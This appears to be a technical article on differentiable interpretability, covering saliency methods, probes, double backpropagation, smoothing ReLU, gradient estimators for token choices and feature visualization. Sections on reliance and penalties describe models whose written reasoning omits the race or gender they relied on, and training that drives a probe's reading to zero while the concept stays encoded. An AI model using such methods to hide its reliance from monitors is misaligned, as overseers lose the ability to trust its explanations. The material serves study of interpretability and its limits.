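# Differentiable interpretability: optimizing inputs, explanations and models through explanation methods

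## Explanations as functions that can be optimized

Differentiable interpretability techniques compute gradients through the tools researchers use to explain neural networks. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations, and many of these tools are built from the same kind of operations, so both can be differentiated. Researchers can calculate how a small change to an image, or to the network itself, would change the explanation, and repeat such changes until they get the explanation they want. They do this to picture what a part of a network responds to, to fit better explanations, and to train networks that reach their answers in an acceptable way.

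The idea dates back to at least 2013, when *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* presented two gradient-based ways to visualize an image classifier: generating an artificial image typical of a class, and mapping the areas of a given photograph that matter most for its class. The paper ended with a plan to use such maps in the learning process.

### A network, its gradient and a bird

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds, a data set for training networks to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds. They combined photographs of birds with separate backgrounds, mostly placing waterbirds over water and landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. A network with standard training classified 97.3% of the test pictures correctly on average, but only 60.0% in the worst of the four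 combinations of bird and background. The high average hid the network's heavy reliance on the background.

A toy version needs just two inputs. Let b be +1 if the bird has the shape of a waterbird and −1 if it has the shape of a landbird. Let h, the habitat in the background, be +1 for water and −1 for land. The network computes two inner numbers and then a score, where a positive score means "waterbird":

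z₁ = b + h,  z₂ = b − h

s = u₁z₁ + u₂z₂

The inner numbers z₁ and z₂ are the network's activations. The multipliers are its weights, written together as θ. They include u₁, u₂ and the plus and minus ones in the first line, which stay fixed for now. Real networks have many layers and often millions or billions of weights, with a nonlinear step between layers, such as replacing negative numbers with zero.

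With u₁ = 1.5 and u₂ = −0.5, the score is s = b + 2h, so the background counts twice as much as the bird. For a waterbird on land (b = 1, h = −1), the activations are 0 and 2 and the score is −1, but the correct answer is 1. The loss measures this error, here as half the squared difference between the two, which is 2.

The gradient of the loss is the list of its derivatives, each of which is the rate at which the loss changes as one quantity changes. Backpropagation computes all of them in one sweep from the end of the computation to the beginning. The derivative of the loss with respect to the score is s − 1 = −2. Multiplying this by the activations gives the derivatives for u₁ and u₂, which are 0 and −4. Multiplying it by the weights u₁ and u₂ gives the derivatives for the activations, which are −3 and 1. One step further back, the derivatives for the inputs are −2 for b and −4 for h. Gradient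 descent then moves each weight a small step in the direction opposite to its derivative. With a step size of 0.1, u₂ rises from −0.5 to −0.1, the score rises from −1 to −0.2, and the loss falls from 2 to 0.72. Training repeats this over many examples.

Training uses only the derivatives with respect to the weights, but the same backward pass also produces those with respect to the inputs, as Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015) point out in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning*. Estimating the input derivatives by changing each input separately would take one run of the network per input. According to *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026), a full gradient often takes only about four to five times as much computation as a single evaluation, plus some extra memory.

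If the awkward pictures are removed, every training waterbird is over water and every landbird is over land. Then b = h, z₂ is always zero, and so is the derivative for u₂. Training brings u₁ to 0.5 and leaves u₂ at its starting value. If u₂ started at 0.5, the network computes s = b and uses only the bird, but if it started at −0.5, the network computes s = h and uses only the background. Both networks have zero loss on every training picture. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) created the same situation with photographs in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, using 2,066 training birds whose class and background matched perfectly. After ordinary training, accuracy on the worst combination of class and background was 51.6%, close to chance.

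### Two kinds of explanation

An explanation method takes a model, and usually an input, and returns a description of what the model computes or relies on. It can be written as a function E(x, θ) of the input x and the model's weights θ. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, define it more narrowly as a map from an input to an object of the same shape, such as a heat map over an image. Including θ in the formula makes clear that the explanation should change when the network does.

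An attribution is a common kind of explanation that assigns each input part or internal concept a number for its influence on the output. The simplest attribution is the input gradient, the derivative of the score with respect to each input. In the toy network, this gradient is u₁ + u₂ for the bird and u₁ − u₂ for the background. The two networks with zero loss have input gradients of (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the attribution distinguishes them even though their loss is the same.

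In a real network, the gradient differs from one picture to the next and describes only the effect of small changes to each. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, notes that the gradient can be too small to be informative for inputs far from the boundary where the classification changes. The gradient also doesn't show how the network processes the inputs that matter. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, note that different attribution methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction.

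Other explanation methods use the activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as the background, from the activations at one layer. A concept direction is a direction in activation space along which a concept varies. A common way to estimate it is to subtract the average activations over inputs without the concept from the average over inputs with it. For the same birds over water and over land, the toy network's difference in (z₁, z₂) is (2, −2). A probe that computes z₁ − z₂ gets 2h, so it recovers the background without error.

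It does so in both of the zero-loss networks, because the activations don't depend on u₁ and u₂. The probe therefore gives the same reading for a network that ignores the background and for one that uses only the background. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) makes the general point that good probe performance shows a correlation between activations and a property, but doesn't show whether the model's predictions involve that property. It describes an experiment in which researchers made a linguistic property the same in every training example, so that it was useless for the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the model's activations.

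### Reliance and expression

We distinguish between a model's reliance on a concept and its expression of that concept. Reliance is how much the model's output changes when the concept changes. Expression is how strongly the concept is present in the model's activations or outputs, whether or not a decision depends on it.

A language model that screens résumés may well detect an applicant's gender, since a first name often reveals it. The employer has to ensure that the recommendation doesn't depend on it. In other cases, the model's output should depend on what it detects. Fel and colleagues observe that to refuse a harmful request, a model must rely on recognizing the harm while keeping harmful content out of its output.

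One can test a model's reliance on a concept from outside by changing the concept in the input and holding the rest constant. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made female and male versions of 2,484 résumés, keeping work history, education and skills identical. Five language models estimated a salary for each version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior one. The male versions received the higher average estimate in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. The versions also differed in descriptive wording ("empathetic" against "decisive", for example), so the name, honorific and pronouns don't explain the whole gap. Where their effect was statistically detectable, it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap.

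Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, studied interview decisions and found gaps in the opposite direction. When prompts contained realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture, models favored women and Black applicants, with differences in interview rates of up to 12%. To test whether open models relied on internal representations of race and gender, they estimated race and gender directions from a separate set of synthetic texts. They then shifted the activations along those directions to the midpoint between the two groups while the models processed the résumés. The gaps shrank, typically to under 1%. This shows that the decisions relied on something that lies along those directions, which a probe alone could not show, but the directions may capture more than race or gender.

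### Faithful explanations and pleasing ones

Karvonen and Marks also had some models write out their reasoning before deciding. The reasoning sounded neutral, and keyword searches and an automated review found no mention of race or gender in it. For one model, they examined the reasoning on 63 résumés where the decision had changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender, and again found no mention of either.

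Reasons like these are plausible without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspecting explanations, since anyone who already understood the model would not need one. A useful explanation may also be unfaithful. They imagine a tool that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, even though the highlights would not show which words the model used. They also treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will be wrong somewhere, but it may be good enough for only some tasks or regions of inputs.

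As a crude check, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and compared the heat maps before and after. The input gradient changed. But Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same picture of the object even when the network no longer recognized anything. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which involves no trained network. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the choice of tasks confounded these experiments, so some of the conclusions may be artifacts of the tasks. However, they do not defend judging maps by eye, and they regard the evaluation of such maps as an open problem.

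### Three things a gradient can change

All of these failures can occur even when nothing is optimized through the explanation. Optimization adds new ones, which depend on what the gradient adjusts.

Optimization can adjust the input while the network stays fixed. A search changes an image to maximize the activation of a neuron or along a concept direction, which shows what that neuron or direction responds to. Du, Liu and Hu (2018) warn in *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* that the search can also produce unrecognizable images that strongly activate the neuron.

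Optimization can adjust the explanation's own parameters, such as the weights of a probe, to find a description that fits the network better than one chosen by hand. But a flexible probe can memorize its training examples, so that its accuracy reflects the probe more than the network.

Optimization can also adjust the model's weights, with a penalty on the explanation added to the loss. Ross describes the aim as models that are "right for the right reasons". In the toy network, the penalty would be the square of the background's attribution, (u₁ − u₂)². It pulls u₂, which the labels left undetermined, to 0.5, and the result is the network that relies on the bird. Penalizing an input gradient requires second derivatives, and some explanation methods have no usable derivative. Training can change the network so that the explanation looks right while the unwanted reliance continues in another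 form.

The toy network can fail in this way once its first layer is free to change. Suppose the penalty applies to the probe's reading, z₁ − z₂, and training arrives at z₁ = z₂ = h with u₁ = u₂ = 0.5. The reading is now zero for every picture, and the score is s = h, which is only the background. Before training, a zero reading would have been good evidence that the layer did not encode the background, but the penalty has now driven the reading to zero even though the layer still encodes it. Fel and colleagues describe the model as "optimized against the very instrument used to observe it", which is why researchers disagree about whether to train AI models this way at all.

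The question is when an explanation remains evidence about a model after someone has optimized an input, the explanation itself or the model through it. In the toy case, a second check is enough, because a new probe trained on z₁ alone would find the background. A network with millions of weights could encode a concept in many more places, and nobody has a complete list of them.

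## Which explanation methods are differentiable, and what to do when one is not

By the chain rule, an explanation method is differentiable if every step in it is. Yoshikawa and Iwata (2024), in *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers*, count most methods for explaining a trained network as differentiable, including those that alter or hide parts of the input. The exceptions contain a step, such as picking the ten most important pixels or the next word of a sentence, whose output usually stays the same when its input changes slightly but occasionally jumps.

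### The main methods and their formulas

A network with two inputs and one hidden unit is enough to compare the main attribution methods. Its score is

f = v · ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)

where ReLU, the rectified linear unit, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. With v = 2, w = (1, 3) and x = (1, 1), the hidden unit has the value 4 and the score is 8.

The input gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ, equals v·wᵢ as long as the hidden unit is positive, which gives (2, 6). Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, note that in a classifier this vector is perpendicular to the decision boundary, so it describes the model's behavior close to the input. Three other methods build on it:

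Gradient × input: xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Integrated gradients: (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x̄ + t(x − x̄)) dt

SmoothGrad: (1/N) Σₙ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x + εₙ)

In a linear model, gradient × input gives each input's exact contribution to the output. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the input. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over copies of the input with random noise added to each. The number of copies is typically between 10 and 50, according to *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019).

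Grad-CAM uses the inner layers of an image classifier. These layers produce feature maps, grids of activations that each show where in the image some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all positions p of a map Aₖ to get a weight αₖ for that map, then adds up the weighted maps:

αₖ = average over p of ∂f/∂Aₖ(p),  map(p) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ(p))

Layer-wise relevance propagation replaces the gradient with its own rule for going backwards. It starts with one unit of relevance at the output. Each unit j then divides its relevance Rⱼ among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

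Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rⱼ · xᵢwⱼᵢ⁺ / Σₘ xₘwⱼₘ⁺

The plus sign means that negative weights count as zero. Other versions of the rule treat them differently.

Occlusion removes part i of the input and records the change, f(x) − f(x without i), so it needs no backward pass. LIME, a related method, hides many random combinations of parts and fits a linear model to the resulting scores. This least-squares fit has an explicit solution, so it also has a derivative.

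In the example, gradient × input, integrated gradients with a zero baseline, and occlusion with zero as the replacement value all give (2, 6). Relevance propagation gives the same split, with shares of 1/4 and 3/4. But if w is (3, −2), the score is 2, and gradient × input and integrated gradients give (6, −4). Occlusion gives (2, −4), because without the first input the hidden unit would be negative and ReLU would set it to zero. Relevance propagation assigns everything to the first input, although the second lowers the score. A penalty on the second input's attribution would change this network under the first three methods but have no effect under relevance propagation.

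Tools that read activations have simpler formulas. A linear probe computes q(z) = c·z + b from the activations z, where c is its direction. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its codes are the coefficients of these directions, and the code for direction k is typically ReLU(eₖ·z + bₖ), with learned eₖ and bₖ.

Fel and colleagues combine the two kinds of tools by applying attribution formulas to a concept direction c inside the network. The gradient version is c·∇f(z), the rate at which the score f changes as the activations z move along c. If the rest of the network is linear, so that f(z) = a·z + b, and the activations vary along c, then all the attributions they consider are zero exactly when a·c = 0. The choice of formula then doesn't affect whether the network passes, although it can when the rest of the network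 is nonlinear.

### Differentiating a derivative

A probe acts like one more layer on top of the activations, so ordinary backpropagation gives the gradient of its output with respect to each weight. A gradient explanation is already a derivative, so training through it requires differentiating again.

Suppose the network in the example, again with w = (1, 3), should not rely on its second input. The penalty is the square of the second entry of the input gradient, (v·w₂)² = 36. Its derivative is 2(v·w₂)·v = 24 with respect to w₂ and 2(v·w₂)·w₂ = 36 with respect to v. One step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 lowers w₂ from 3 to 2.76 and v from 2 to 1.64. The second entry of the gradient drops from 6 to about 4.53. The first entry also drops, from 2 to 1.64, because both inputs reach the score through v. The penalty therefore also weakens the network's use of the input it should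 rely on, and only the loss on the labels can restore it.

Drucker and Le Cun (1991) introduced double backpropagation in *Improving generalization performance in character recognition* to make networks more accurate on new characters. They added a loss term that penalizes large changes in the output when the input changes slightly. Ross and his coauthors later applied the method to explanations by penalizing the gradient only for the parts of each input that a person had marked as irrelevant.

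Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, describes the computation as ordinary backpropagation through a network of twice the depth. The first half is the original forward pass, and the second half is the backward pass that produces the explanation. Backpropagation now starts at the explanation and runs through both halves in reverse. It has to account for two effects of each weight on the explanation. The weight multiplies the signal in the backward pass, and it also changes the forward activations, which determine the slopes of the nonlinear functions in its own layer and later ones. In a ReLU network, the slopes are 0 or 1 and small changes leave them as they are, so only the first effect remains when the explanation is the gradient of a raw output score.

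The software must also be able to differentiate its own backward pass. The deep learning library Chainer builds the backward step of every operation from differentiable functions (*Chainer*, 2019). If an operation had a fast but opaque backward step, the software would be unable to differentiate through that step, even if the mathematical derivative exists.

### The cost in time and memory

For a network with L layers, Etmann counts 2L − 1 of the most computationally intensive layer operations in an ordinary training step. Penalizing the gradient of the loss raises this to 4L − 1, and penalizing any other gradient generally raises it to 5L − 2. With ten layers, the counts are 19, 39 and 48. Penalizing the gradient of the loss takes less computation because ordinary training already computes most of it. Penalizing the gradients of all C outputs requires a separate double backpropagation for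 each, though Etmann shows how to merge part of the work in ReLU networks and save almost a third.

A benchmark on ICLR Blogposts measured a closely related operation, the derivative of a gradient along one chosen direction. This operation took two to four times as long as computing a gradient and used two to three times as much memory. It uses more memory because backpropagation keeps the values from the forward pass until it needs them, and a second backpropagation must also keep the values from the first backward pass.

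Finite differences avoid the second backward sweep through the gradient computation. *Understanding Gradient Regularization in Deep Learning* (2022) uses them for penalties on gradients with respect to the weights. The method computes ordinary gradients at two nearby points and divides their difference by the distance between the points. The same idea works for input gradients. In the example, the derivative of the score with respect to w₂ is v·x₂ = 2, and the derivative with respect to v is the hidden value, 4. Raising x₂ from 1 to 1.1 changes these to 2.2 and 4.3. The differences divided by 0.1 are 2 and 3, and multiplying them by 2 · 6 gives the same 24 and 36 as before. The result is exact only because f is linear in x₂ around this point. On a curved function, a large shift gives an inaccurate answer, while a very small one leads to rounding errors.

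Language models add a memory problem. Most are transformers, whose attention operation compares the tokens of a text (words or pieces of words) with each other, producing a table that grows with the square of the text's length. Fast implementations such as FlashAttention never store the whole table, but they don't support a second backward pass. *FlashBoB* (Givans, Crawshaw and Liu, 2026) reports that all the accelerated versions of attention in PyTorch, a widely used library, have the same limitation, so exact second derivatives require a slower version that does store large tables. For a single attention layer of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, this version ran out of memory on an 80 GB graphics processor at 8,192 tokens.

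The replacement computes the table in small blocks and discards each block after use. For Llama 3.2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, it reduced the time for a full training step with second derivatives at 4,096 tokens from 653 to 247 milliseconds, and peak memory from 152.5 to 39.8 GiB. The experiments tested optimizers that use second derivatives, not explanation penalties, so the savings for penalties may differ. But a penalty on a gradient that passes through attention needs the same operation.

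### Why ReLU blocks a search over inputs

In the example, the input gradient is (v·w₁, v·w₂), which doesn't contain x, so its derivative with respect to x is zero. Gradient descent can train the weights through this explanation, as the calculation above did, but it can't search for an input that changes the explanation. The explanation jumps to (0, 0) if x moves far enough for the hidden unit to become negative, but the zero derivative doesn't show that this jump exists or in which direction it lies.

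The same is true of larger ReLU networks. Etmann explains that they divide the input space into regions with flat sides, and that within each region the raw score is a linear function plus a constant. The input gradient is constant inside a region and jumps at its borders, but it varies with the weights, which is why training still works. The gradient also jumps during training when a weight update moves an example into a different region, but averaging the penalty over a batch makes these jumps less severe.

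The first derivative of ReLU is a step from 0 to 1, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the step. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) treats this second derivative as a Dirac delta, an infinitely narrow spike at zero that an optimizer almost never lands on.

To get a usable signal, Dombrowski and colleagues replace ReLU with a smooth function during the search:

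softplus(z) = (1/β) · log(1 + e^(βz))

The slope of softplus rises gradually from 0 to 1, and a larger β makes the function more similar to ReLU. With β = 1, the score in the example barely changes, from 8 to about 8.04, and the input gradient becomes about (1.96, 5.89). This gradient now depends on x. The derivative of its second entry is about 0.11 with respect to x₁ and 0.32 with respect to x₂, so the search has a direction to follow. With β = 10, both derivatives are smaller than 10⁻¹⁵. A softplus this close to ReLU gives the search almost no signal unless the hidden unit is near zero, so β has to be small enough to provide a signal and large enough to keep the network's behavior roughly the same. After the search, Dombrowski and colleagues test the image on the original ReLU network, since success on the softplus version alone would not count.

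They also prove that, for a network with a single ReLU unit, averaging the gradient over noise from a certain distribution gives exactly the gradient of a softplus network. SmoothGrad is therefore closely related to softplus smoothing, but the equality holds only for the average over infinitely many noise samples. With 20 samples, SmoothGrad in a ReLU network is an average of 20 piecewise constant functions, so backpropagating through it to the input still gives zero almost everywhere. Replacing ReLU with softplus gives a nonzero derivative even with a single sample.

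### Steps without a derivative

An explanation method can use randomness and still be differentiable. SmoothGrad's noise and LIME's random masks don't depend on the network's weights, so once drawn, they can be treated as constants. Problems arise when the method makes a choice that depends on the quantities the gradient is supposed to change.

Selecting the top k items is such a choice. Yoshikawa and Iwata encountered it when they trained networks to score well on two tests of faithfulness. The insertion test adds the most important pixels to a blank image and measures how quickly the class probability rises. The deletion test removes them from the original image and measures how quickly it falls. Both tests depend on which pixels have the highest attributions, and a small change in the attributions usually leaves that selection the same. Yoshikawa and Iwata replaced the all-or-nothing selection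 with a soft one, in which a pixel with attribution φ gets the weight

r = 1 / (1 + e^(−T(φ − t)))

Here t lies halfway between the lowest attribution that is kept and the highest that isn't. Suppose four pixels have attributions of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, and the test keeps two. Then t is 0.55, and with T = 10 the weights are about 0.97, 0.62, 0.38 and 0.01. The third pixel should be removed completely but still has a weight of 0.38. With T = 100, the weights are nearly 1, 1, 0 and 0, but the first and last pixels get almost no gradient.

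Some sparse autoencoders keep only the k largest codes and set the rest to zero. The codes that are kept have ordinary derivatives, but a code just below the cutoff has zero gradient, even though a small increase would put it among the k largest.

In *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, Plumb, Al-Shedivat and colleagues replace the whole explanation method with a differentiable stand-in. They wanted to train networks that LIME and MAPLE could explain accurately. (MAPLE uses decision trees to decide which examples count as similar.) At each training step, they sample points around an example, fit a linear model to the network's outputs there and penalize the error of the fit. With d input features, the fit takes on the order of d³ operations, so they also offer a version that needs less computation because it varies one random feature at a time. In their regression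 experiments, the full version improved the measured quality of LIME's and MAPLE's actual explanations on test data by at least about 25%, so the stand-in was close enough to the real methods for this purpose.

### Choosing words

A language model that writes an explanation computes a probability for every possible next token and then picks one. A small change in the weights changes the probabilities but usually not the chosen token, so this step passes back no useful gradient. Natural language autoencoders have this problem because they describe activations in words and then reconstruct the activations from the description.

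The simplest version is a single choice b, such as whether the explanation mentions a certain word. It is 1 (the word is mentioned) with probability p and 0 otherwise. If the loss is (b − 0.4)², it equals 0.36 when the word is mentioned and 0.16 when it isn't, so the expected loss is 0.16 + 0.2p. Its derivative with respect to p is 0.2, so training should lower p to zero.

A continuous relaxation lets b take values between 0 and 1. If b is set to p, the loss is (p − 0.4)², and training stops at p = 0.4, where the explanation "40% mentions" the word. A real explanation either mentions the word or doesn't, and if the model then includes it with probability 0.4, it makes the worse choice 40% of the time. The relaxation biases the gradient, which is correct for the relaxed problem but wrong for the actual one.

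Gumbel-softmax is a relaxation that stays closer to real choices. For options with probabilities pᵢ, it computes

yᵢ = e^((log pᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ e^((log pⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

The noise gᵢ follows a Gumbel distribution, so option i has the largest log pᵢ + gᵢ with probability exactly pᵢ. When the temperature τ is low, one yᵢ is nearly 1 and the rest are nearly 0, so the bias is small. But the gradient is then close to zero for most draws of the noise and very large for a few, so the estimator has high variance and it takes many draws to get a reliable average.

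A straight-through estimator samples b on the forward pass and treats b as equal to p on the backward pass. Later parts of the computation receive an actual token, but the gradient is the derivative of the loss at b, 2(b − 0.4). At p = 0.2, this is 1.2 when the model mentions the word and −0.8 when it doesn't, for an average of −0.4. The true derivative is 0.2, so the estimator has the wrong sign here, and on average it pushes p up to 0.4 and keeps it there. The bias may be harmless in other problems, but drawing more samples doesn't remove it.

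The score-function estimator, the basis of policy-gradient methods in reinforcement learning, is unbiased. It multiplies the loss of each sampled choice by the derivative of the log probability of that choice. At p = 0.2, this gives 0.36/0.2 = 1.8 when the model mentions the word and −0.16/0.8 = −0.2 when it doesn't. The average is exactly 0.2, but four out of five samples have the wrong sign. The standard deviation is 0.8, four times the quantity being estimated, so reducing the typical error to 0.02 would take about 1,600 samples. Subtracting the expected loss, 0.2 · 0.36 + 0.8 · 0.16 = 0.2, from each loss before multiplying lowers the standard deviation to 0.3 without adding bias. A long explanation involves hundreds of choices and usually gets a single score at the end, which makes it hard to tell how much each choice contributed.

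The score-function estimator needs only the value of the loss, not its derivative. The loss can therefore come from a separate program, another model or a person who reads the explanation and rates it. Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers often train a model to predict them, but optimization can then exploit that model's errors.

A differentiable score can also be used this way. Fel and colleagues split the gradient of a probe's score on generated text into two terms. The first treats the score as a fixed number and makes low-scoring text more likely, as when a probe's score is part of the reward. The second, which we call the direct gradient, changes the activations so that the same text gets a lower score. Developers can leave out the direct gradient even when the probe is differentiable.

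### Gradients that exist but don't help

A method can be differentiable at every step and still give the optimizer a gradient too small to be useful. Converting the example's score of 8 into a probability with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−f)), gives 0.9997, where the function's slope is only about 0.0003. The gradient of the probability is about (0.0007, 0.002), so the squared penalty on its second entry drops from 36 to about 0.000004. The network relies on the second input as much as before, but its output is saturated. Raising v would make the penalty even smaller, because the logistic function gets flatter as the score rises.

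Ross and colleagues instead sum the log probabilities over the classes and penalize the gradient of that sum, which worked best in their experiments. With two classes, this gradient is (1 − 2p) times the gradient of the score. For the confident network above, it is almost exactly (2, 6) up to sign, so the penalty works again. But the factor (1 − 2p) is zero when both classes are equally likely, so this penalty is weakest at the decision boundary.

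Integrated gradients handles saturation differently because its path includes points where the probability is still changing. With a baseline of zero, it assigns about 0.125 to the first input and 0.375 to the second, which together account for the whole rise in probability from 0.5 to 0.9997.

The input gradient of a deep image classifier can be noisy, differing sharply between neighboring pixels. Torres Figueroa, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Learning Paradigm for Interpretable Gradients*, attribute this to nonlinear functions such as ReLU and to layers that reduce the image's resolution. They trained networks to make the ordinary input gradient resemble the output of Guided Backpropagation, which looks cleaner. They kept the guided version as a fixed target by applying a stop-gradient, which treats it as a constant on the backward pass. Each training step took five passes through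 the network instead of two.

With a small network, MobileNet-V2, accuracy rose from 59.4% to 62.4%. When only the areas highlighted by Grad-CAM remained visible, the average relative loss in class probability shrank from 44.6% to 40.9%. With ResNet-18, accuracy fell by about half a percentage point and this loss shrank from 30.2% to 28.1%. Results on the deletion test were slightly worse for both networks.

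Guided Backpropagation is also a questionable target, because its pictures hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomized the network's weights. Training toward it may make the gradient smoother and easier to optimize, but a gradient that looks like a clean outline of the object is not necessarily a better description of what the network uses.

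## Optimizing the input: feature visualization and fragile explanations

Feature visualization is a search for an input that strongly activates a chosen part of a network. The same kind of search can find a small change to an ordinary input that alters its explanation but not the network's prediction. Researchers use this second search to test how stable explanations are.

### Climbing the gradient of a neuron

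Neuroscientists study a brain cell by looking for the stimuli that make it fire most. In *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) describe activation maximization as a way to synthesize such stimuli for both artificial networks and brains. Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced the method for artificial networks in 2009.

The method starts with the choice of a target a(x), which can be the activation of one neuron, the average over a feature map, the score of a class, or the position of the activations along a concept direction. The search then starts from an image of random noise and repeats one step:

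x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x

Backpropagation provides the derivatives, and the update moves each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation, with step size η. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) compares this to ordinary training, but with the weights frozen and the input changing. The activation usually has many peaks, and which one the search reaches depends on the starting noise.

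Suppose an image is a row of four pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, and a neuron's activation is their sum weighted by (−0.1, 0.3, −0.1, 0.3). The gradient equals these weights for every image, so the search darkens the first and third pixels and brightens the other two until it reaches the stripes (0, 1, 0, 1), where the activation is 0.6.

Using the gradient to change a real image so that it activates a neuron produces something that looks like noise. A typical classifier takes 224 × 224 pixels with three color values each, or 150,528 numbers. If each number has a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, changing every number by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign raises the activation by about 15, although hardly anyone could see the change. Each pixel has little effect, but the gradient adjusts all of them at once. The result is a fine pattern that activates the neuron strongly but never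 occurs in photographs. This pattern solves the optimization problem, but it doesn't show which photographs activate the neuron.

### From noise to recognizable pictures

One remedy is to penalize unnatural images by maximizing a(x) − λR(x), where R(x) is the penalty and λ sets its strength. *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) uses total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighboring pixels. The stripes have a total variation of 3, so with λ = 0.08 the value of the objective drops from 0.6 to 0.36. The best row is now (0, 1, 1, 1), with an activation of 0.5, a total variation of 1 and a value of 0.42.

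This row looks like an edge between dark and bright, which is easier to recognize than stripes. But the third pixel is now bright even though brightness there lowers the activation, so the picture misrepresents what the neuron responds to. Every method that makes visualizations look more natural carries this risk, because some of what the viewer sees comes from the penalty rather than the network.

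Another remedy is to shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes keep growing. The stripes depend on the exact alignment of pixels, so shifting them by one pixel to (1, 0, 1, 0) lowers the activation from 0.6 to −0.2. A uniformly bright row has an activation of 0.4 in either position.

The search can also adjust an image's Fourier coefficients instead of its pixels. Any image is a sum of waves, and these coefficients give each wave's magnitude (how strong it is) and phase (where its crests lie). Optimizing them allows the same images as optimizing pixels, but it changes which patterns grow fastest. If the software divides each coefficient by its wave's frequency before building the image, the derivative for that coefficient shrinks by the same factor, so each step's change to the wave is scaled by the inverse square of the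 frequency. For the same pixel gradient, a wave with ten times the frequency grows a hundred times more slowly, so broad shapes appear before fine noise. According to *DORA* (2022), the Fourier version produces less noisy images than earlier methods.

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and Schubert (2017) found that simple methods of this kind could produce state-of-the-art pictures, and that the remaining flaws were often optimization problems with standard solutions. They used GoogLeNet (also called Inception V1), an image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. The pictures in Google Research's accompanying announcement, also titled *Feature Visualization* (2017), progress from edges in early layers to textures, patterns and finally parts of objects.

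*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) notes that these techniques were harder to apply to deeper networks. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) introduced MACO, which fixes the magnitude of every wave at a value typical of natural images and optimizes only the phases. The search can no longer strengthen the fine waves, but it can move waves relative to each other, which determines where edges and shapes appear. *Sparks of Explainability* reports that MACO produces clearer pictures for large modern networks without a separate image-generating model. The constraint doesn't guarantee a natural image, because natural magnitudes with random phases look like cloudy noise. Participants in the 2023 paper's human study found a vision transformer harder to interpret than two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and VGG16.

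### Searching for text

Tokens can't be changed gradually, as pixel values can. A search can freely adjust their embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model converts them into, but the results usually match no actual tokens, and replacing them with the nearest ones can lose most of the activation. Even a search over actual tokens tends to produce gibberish, for the same reason that the plain search over pixels produces noise.

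Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, addressed both problems with an algorithm called Evolutionary Prompt Optimization. It looks for a text t that maximizes

a(t) − λ · (average cross-entropy per token of t)

Cross-entropy measures how unlikely each token is under a language model, so λ controls the trade-off between activation and fluency. The best trade-off varies between neurons, so the algorithm optimizes eight texts at once, each with a different λ.

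In each round, backpropagation estimates how much every possible token at every position would improve the objective. These estimates are unreliable because they extrapolate from a gradient to a jump between tokens, so the algorithm uses them only to select 512 promising tokens per position. It then makes 32 variants of each text, each with one token replaced, runs the model on all of them, and keeps the best text for each λ. This avoids the bias of a continuous relaxation because the final comparison uses actual text. After every 30 rounds, the algorithm restarts from a single text to escape dead ends. A search of 300 rounds took about 200 seconds on one graphics processor.

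Thompson and colleagues tested the algorithm on Pythia-12B, a language model with about 12 billion parameters, using texts of 12 tokens. In one test, the algorithm had to make "dog" the most likely next word without using "dog" in the text. It succeeded with "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your", which has a perplexity of 91. Perplexity is another measure of how unexpected a text is, and 121 is one standard deviation above the average for training text of this length. The text that favored "dog" most strongly was gibberish, with a perplexity of 18,840.

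A neuron in layer 10 responded to phrases that introduce examples, such as "for example", "i.e." and the Spanish "ejemplo", and also to misspellings such as "exmaple". Combinations like "ie example, if" also activated it strongly, which suggests that it adds up evidence from several phrases. Such combinations are rare in ordinary text, so scanning a data set would hardly ever find them.

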